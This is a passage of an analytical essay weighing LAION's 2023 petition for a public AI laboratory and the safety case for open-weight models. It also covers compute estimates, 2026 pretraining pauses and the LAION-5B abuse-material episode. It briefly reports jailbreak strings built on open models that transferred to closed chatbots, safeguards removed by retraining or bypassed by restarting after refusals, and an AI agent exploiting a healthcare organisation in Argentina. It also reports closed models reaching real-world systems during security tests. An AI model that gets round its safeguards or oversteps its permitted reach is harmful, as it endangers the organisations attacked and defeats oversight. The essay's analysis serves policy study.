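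Schuhmann's argument is stronger for smaller projects. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms and hardware reduce the computing power a given ability requires, and that controls give people a reason to evade them. An inspector who finds a large data centre also doesn't know whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers with an old one. A government would need reports from the operator and some way to check them, so a pause depends on the kind of auditing that LAION left out of its petition.

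Since then, two leading companies have voluntarily and publicly slowed down. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on broad data.) Amodei wanted time to improve alignment and the security of the weights, and said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from advancing the frontier, many of them to alignment.

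*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (December 2026) modelled a much smaller effect on the field in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, with the pause delaying dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages anyway, and outsiders couldn't tell whether this was the case.

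These episodes count against the idea that companies will never slow down, or will do so only for show, but they are poor evidence that a government could force them to. Amodei now wants legislation, but the five principles he proposed do not include a public laboratory. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a general pacing of the frontier.

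Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic, by racing to set a good example, induces others to race. The same objection applies to LAION's facility. If models will get more powerful anyway, a public laboratory may at least keep independent researchers involved, but it also adds a well-funded competitor. Schuhmann's premise supports building the laboratory only if its safety work would do more good than the added competition would do harm, and LAION never tried to show that.

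### Whether a public laboratory can keep up

LAION's best evidence was its own work. According to Tan and colleagues, the OpenCLIP models LAION trained on public supercomputers matched or outperformed comparable closed models when they came out. People have downloaded OpenCLIP models more than 60 million times, and LAION's language-and-audio model CLAP had 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026. Jitsev is not a neutral source on LAION's success, but the download counts are public. However, these models were small enough to train on the JUWELS supercomputer. Jitsev himself told Hahn that public supercomputers were still too small compared with what the industrial laboratories had.

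Large language models are the real test. A standard rule of thumb puts training compute at six FLOPs for each weight and each token, or piece of text, in the training data. BigScience's model BLOOM has 176 billion weights and saw 366 billion tokens. That makes

6 × 176 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 366 × 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs,

about 4% of the lower estimate for GPT-4. BLOOM was slightly larger than OpenAI's GPT-3 and appeared two years after it.

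Apertus came much closer. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, along with its data and code. The developers trained its larger version, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. That works out at 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs, almost two thirds of the same GPT-4 estimate. Two and a half years after the petition, one small country had carried out a fully open training run of roughly the size LAION wanted. By then the largest private runs were more than ten times as big.

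OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, runs the EU's largest current open-model project. It recently received more than 10 million GPU-hours on four public supercomputers. At the 40% efficiency of a well-run job, that allocation amounts to between 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, depending on the chips, so it might just be enough for one training run like GPT-4's. The 100,000 chips LAION proposed would have delivered 10 million GPU-hours in about four days. Colossus 2, at the size Epoch AI projected for July 2026, could deliver 10 million H100-hours in about nine hours. The consortium has so far released mostly small reference models, and Tan and colleagues call their quality "unremarkable" beside leading open-weight families such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

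Divided effort, as well as limited money, holds public laboratories back. European governments have paid for separate models, including French, Swedish, Finnish and Norwegian ones, and Tan and colleagues think this split public computing power so finely that no project had enough for a frontier model. Their account supports LAION's case for pooling resources. Overall, the evidence suggests that public laboratories can do excellent work at any scale their machines allow, but that with today's budgets they reach the size of a frontier training run two years or more after companies do.

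The comment on openPetition signed Thomas Dietterich claimed that untruthfulness made language models unfit for most applications, which has turned out wrong. Programmers have increasingly adopted coding agents that run on such models since late 2025, and in June 2026 METR was considering whether Mythos 5 could automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though it thought the model probably could not. LAION judged the technology's prospects better than its critic did. But the commenter also wanted a greater diversity of approaches, and that makes more sense now than in 2023. A public laboratory that copies the companies' methods with a fraction of their computing power will usually trail them, but it could lead in research that they neglect.

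### From training models to running them

Tan and colleagues revised LAION's case in 2026, arguing that open source alone will not democratise AI because weights are "inert" until somebody pays for the chips to run them and the engineers to adapt them. They compare open models to a library of free books so large that nobody can find one without hiring a guide. They conclude that public money should also cover inference (running a trained model to answer queries), later training and data. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that pools donated computing power from several countries, already does some of this and is the main provider of Apertus.

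Tan and colleagues argue that regulation is essential but insufficient, because it can curb harmful behaviour but does little to ensure that people have access to good models. This is convincing about access, but it doesn't establish that the public needs a frontier model of its own. A state could instead pay to run the best open-weight model available and train a replacement only if companies stopped releasing them. However, a laboratory takes years to set up, so it may be too late to start one by the time the companies stop.

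Tan and colleagues concede that worries about slow, inefficient and easily captured public projects are valid, but point to GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope as successes. These examples offer limited reassurance. Hubble was launched years late with a misshapen mirror, and it had no close competitor. Public bodies have often built things that no company would pay for, but an AI laboratory has to keep pace with companies that are spending far more. Tan and colleagues are more convincing when they suggest redirecting money that governments already spend on AI, for instance on commercial services, and supporting existing non-profits instead of running everything through the state.

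The plan has become less centralised since 2023. A CERN for AI is now one option among several, alongside an "Airbus for AI" made up of many national bodies, each run as a public utility. Tan and colleagues also give audits a place they lacked in the petition. Governments could make access for auditors a condition of public funding, require developers to keep each version of a model for later inspection, and separate the operators of the machines from the developers under review. A public body can impose these terms on anyone who takes its money or uses its chips, even if it doesn't train a frontier model itself.

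## Whether open release makes advanced AI safer

LAION wanted the facility's models to be public partly for safety. Schuhmann and colleagues expected academics and open-source enthusiasts to identify and deal with risks "more rapidly and transparently" if they had the models and the training data. For this to work, many people must examine the published model and data, including some with skills the developer lacks, and they must find faults that the developer missed. Somebody must then repair the faults, and the repaired version must replace the faulty one. Most of the dispute is about these last two steps.

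### The argument from transparency

In its April 2023 letter to the European Parliament, LAION wrote that open data, models and code would let outsiders audit a system's performance, develop ways to study its inner workings, identify risks and prepare countermeasures. LAION went further that September in a second letter, *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act*, which calls open models "inherently safer than closed-source counterparts" and cites the open-source operating system Linux as an example of how a large community keeps software secure. LAION's online summary, *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), states that global scrutiny allows people to find vulnerabilities and fix them promptly. The letter's supporters included the board of ELLIS and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist.

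Linux is good evidence that public scrutiny can produce secure software. But a programmer who finds a fault in Linux can usually rewrite the faulty lines, and most computers will install the fix as a routine update. A model's faults lie in billions of weights that no person wrote, and often nobody knows which ones to change.

LAION also asked the Parliament to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying models. That works for a company that sells a medical or banking product, but it does little about someone who downloads a model and misuses it in private, because no regulator knows that this user exists.

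Schuhmann told Smith that people design weapons to cause damage, whereas an AI model is "more like a magic wand". He expected some people to use it for harm but most to use it for public security. He recalled the alarm about computer viruses in the 1990s. Viruses did not swamp the internet, he argued, because most users have a substantial interest in keeping it safe.

A well-meaning majority can protect people only if it responds in time. People can usually remove a virus from a computer and fix the flaw that let it in. But if a model helped one person cause mass deaths, everyone else would respond too late. The analogy with computer viruses therefore works for harms that defenders can contain or repair, and Schuhmann did not show that all harms from AI are of that kind.

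### Objections on the petition page

In the highest-rated argument against the petition on openPetition, a visitor wrote that "half of ML researchers" saw at least a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and linked to a survey by the research group AI Impacts. Another visitor objected to putting a system that could help design something lethal into every home, and to speeding up research on machines that nobody knows how to steer.

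AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, but only 738 of them (17%) answered at least some of the questions. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The visitor's claim was therefore nearly right about the people who answered. But the median estimate was 5%, and a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero. Two other questions asked explicitly about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median answers were 5% and 10%.

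The article the visitor linked to, Grace (2023), *How bad a future do ML researchers expect*, also reports that respondents on average assigned a 14% probability to extremely bad outcomes and 24% to extremely good ones. The share who thought an extremely bad outcome was at least as likely as not had risen from 3% in 2016 to 9%.

These figures are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they aren't about open release. The first visitor's objection applies to any work on more capable AI, including OpenAI's. The second visitor's objection is more relevant to LAION's plan, because it matters who can run a dangerous model.

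A web search found no replies to the petition on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, though some may exist there or elsewhere. The more detailed criticism below is of open release in general.

### How a released model differs from Linux

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, many of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. They call a model open source if its architecture and weights are public, so their argument covers every open-weight model. They agreed that openness had been good for most software and for AI up to then. They also thought that the models of 2023 were probably not yet capable enough to cause the most extreme harms.

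The first argument against open release is that nobody can undo it. A company that discovers misuse through its API can block the user or change the model. If it has published the weights, people can keep using them even after it discovers misuse.

Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Some filters are separate programs that run alongside the model, and a user can leave them out. Developers train other safeguards into the weights, but a user can retrain the model without anyone else seeing the data. Retraining is far cheaper than building a model. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train and 0.2 to 6 cents to run on a 750-word prompt.

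Finally, fixes do not reach every copy of a released model. Many people fail to update ordinary software too, even though updates protect them. But a safety fix for a model often removes an ability, so anyone who wants that ability, for good or bad reasons, will keep the old version.

Open weights can also expose other models to attack. Researchers used open models to generate strings of text that made those models obey harmful requests, and the same method worked on GPT-4 and on Google's and Anthropic's chatbots. Seger and colleagues rightly count this as a risk. But it also supports LAION's case, because outside researchers used open weights to find a flaw in closed products and then published it.

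Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on what attackers could have got anyway, how many people will work on defences, and how easily they can make and distribute a remedy. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that open release favours attackers more in AI than in software, and expected the balance to vary from model to model. Their caution is justified, and it makes LAION's use of "inherently" hard to defend.

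### What researchers need access to

LAION's strongest argument for openness is that outsiders need it for research. Seger and colleagues partly agreed, but pointed out that different kinds of research need different kinds of access. The last row of the table adds training data, which is LAION's own concern.

| Research | What researchers must be able to do | Whether an API is enough |
|---|---|---|
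| Testing abilities and safety | send prompts and read the answers | often |
| Alignment, making models reflect people's values | retrain the model | sometimes, if the API allows it and the provider discloses enough |
| Interpretability, explaining how a model works inside | read and change its weights and internal activity | only if it gives nearly full access |
| Tracing behaviour to its source | search the training data | no, and the weights alone are not enough either |

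Poor disclosure can undermine research even when an API gives researchers access to the models. One group wanted to measure how a training method affected OpenAI's models, but gave up the comparison because it could not tell whether the models were built from the same base model.

In 2023, Seger and colleagues doubted that open weights would do much for safety research on the largest models, because interpretability methods did not yet scale to them and many academics lacked the hardware to run them. LAION's plan would have solved the hardware problem by providing computing power along with the weights, as the National Deep Inference Fabric now does on a smaller scale.

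They proposed two main alternatives to immediate publication. One is staged release, in which a developer offers successively more powerful versions through an API, watches how people use each one, and fixes problems before releasing the next. If every stage needs many new safeguards, the developer learns that publishing the weights would be unsafe, because users could remove all those safeguards. Staged release means delay for the people who would benefit and for the developer, whose competitors may not wait.

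The other alternative is structured access, either through an API with deeper permissions or by letting chosen researchers download the weights under agreed conditions. Downloaded weights can leak. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to selected researchers, and the weights were on the open internet a week later. Companies may also favour researchers who suit their interests, so Seger and colleagues suggested that an independent body could decide who gets access.

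A public laboratory would be well placed to offer structured access, since it would have no product to protect from criticism. Such access would give researchers most of what LAION wanted for them, but it would not do the same for small companies and public offices, which need to run and adapt a model on their own machines to be independent of its supplier.

### The case of LAION-5B

LAION's image dataset shows how outsiders can find problems in openly released data, which the publisher can then fix. LAION published LAION-5B in March 2022. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 suspected links to child sexual abuse material in it, of which outside checks had confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset and its smaller predecessor, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

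Stanford could carry out this check because the dataset was public. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done the same with the data behind DALL-E, so LAION was right that openness lets outsiders find faults. But the links had been available for 21 months before outsiders found them, and the cleaned version took another eight. Only about one in every 1.8 million entries was a suspected link, so people browsing the dataset were unlikely to come across one, and having a team that knew what to look for mattered more than having many people look.

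The replacement step failed because LAION could withdraw its own copy of the dataset but not the copies others had downloaded, and Stability AI had already trained Stable Diffusion on the dataset. Publication had also done harm by giving anyone who downloaded the list a way to find illegal images. LAION had published only links to images, so a website could still break a link by deleting the image, but there is no equivalent remedy for published model weights.

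Openness also made LAION easier to sue. Besides the artists' complaints about consent, one visitor to the petition page objected that LAION had relied on permission for research and then given the data to commercial companies. A German photographer sued LAION in April 2023 to have his pictures removed. The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the case in September 2024, in a ruling on copyright law's exceptions for text and data mining. The case concerned LAION's dataset, so it didn't settle what companies may do with models they train on such data. The case also gives developers a reason to keep their data secret, because photographers can hardly object to uses of their work that they can't discover.

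### Laboratories for high-risk work

LAION proposed safety laboratories with graded security levels, as in biology, and so accepted that some AI work is too dangerous to do in the open. This is hard to reconcile with the later claim that open models are inherently safer.

An AI facility could keep its model weights inside and still publish its findings, much as a biological laboratory can contain a dangerous virus and publish what its scientists learn. But outsiders would be unable to check the findings by running the model, which was LAION's complaint about OpenAI, and the model would not be open source in LAION's sense. Selected outsiders could get structured access at most. The International Center for Future Generations later accepted a similar loss of openness for the most dangerous models. Seger and colleagues also discussed a CERN-like collaboration on safety research, but considered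 careful limits on membership and strong information security essential.

The petition does not specify who would classify a model as high-risk. Its only criterion is a "broad scientific consensus" about which developments would do harm, but someone would still have to judge each model, preferably before it is trained. That is difficult because developers have often discovered a model's abilities only after release.

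Consensus is a poor test when experts disagree as widely as they did in the AI Impacts survey. If a model counts as high-risk only once most experts agree, then disagreement leads to release, and nobody can reverse the release if the worried experts are right. LAION applied the test twice in its April letter, and both times disagreement would have meant fewer restrictions. It wanted a sandbox for the highest-risk systems "identified by broad scientific consensus", and it objected to the AI Act's definition of general-purpose AI because the definition lacked such consensus. The opposite rule, under which a model stays unreleased until experts agree that it is safe, would let a few pessimists block harmless models for years.

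It would be better to separate the scientific question from the political one. Experts who disagree about the risk of extinction can still agree on tests for particular dangerous abilities, and on which results should prevent a model's release. For an open model, the tests would also have to cover how users could change it by retraining it. Elected institutions can decide how much risk to accept. Schuhmann came close to this view when he asked Smith how one should weigh an AI that could cure cancer within five years against a 0.001% chance of disaster. He said he could not decide this alone and that it needed a democratic process.

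### Open models and attackers in 2026

The dispute intensified again in July 2026 after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. It performed nearly as well as US frontier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Companies that feared restrictions responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

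The companies repeated LAION's argument that many outside examiners make a model safer, and they also drew on the history of open-source software. They conceded that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that closed models are not safe by default, since outsiders may be unable to detect their failures and relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also argued that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers.

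Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's behalf three days later. He opposed a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

Both sides had money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that companies with closed models would gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the letter, sell the chips or computing services that customers use to run open models. OpenAI also signed the letter, after warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

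Open models are now probably only months behind closed ones. Amodei estimated that Chinese developers could get within a few months of the US frontier by distillation (training a model on another model's output), and many of the companies doing this publish their weights. An open GPT-4-class model would have been a large step in 2023, but today it would give attackers nothing they cannot already download. A public laboratory that kept up with the frontier would still have to decide whether releasing its weights was safe, but withholding them might delay the spread of a new ability by only a few months.

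Cyberattacks provide the best evidence so far of what attackers do with open models. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. At that point, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably.

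Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reported that by November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold API access. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said that the safeguards of older open models were easy to overcome, and that a user who met a refusal could start again. In one case, an AI agent given only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a weakness at a healthcare organisation in Argentina within 90 minutes.

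This supports the warning about removable safeguards. It also partly supports Schuhmann's comparison with computer viruses, because the NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks used only known weaknesses and were noisy enough for defenders to notice. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also quotes the agency as saying that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which mostly hurts organisations that neglect basic security.

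The NCSC did not say how many of the attacks involved open models rather than resold access to closed ones, so its warning can't show how much harm open release has added. Closed models had also caused trouble that summer, when several companies' models reached real-world systems during security tests.

Experience with cyberattacks is a limited guide to biological risks. An organisation can often correct a software fault within days, but Anthropic's chief executive feared that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He therefore wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The safety laboratories LAION proposed could have done that kind of testing, provided they had the authority to stop a release.
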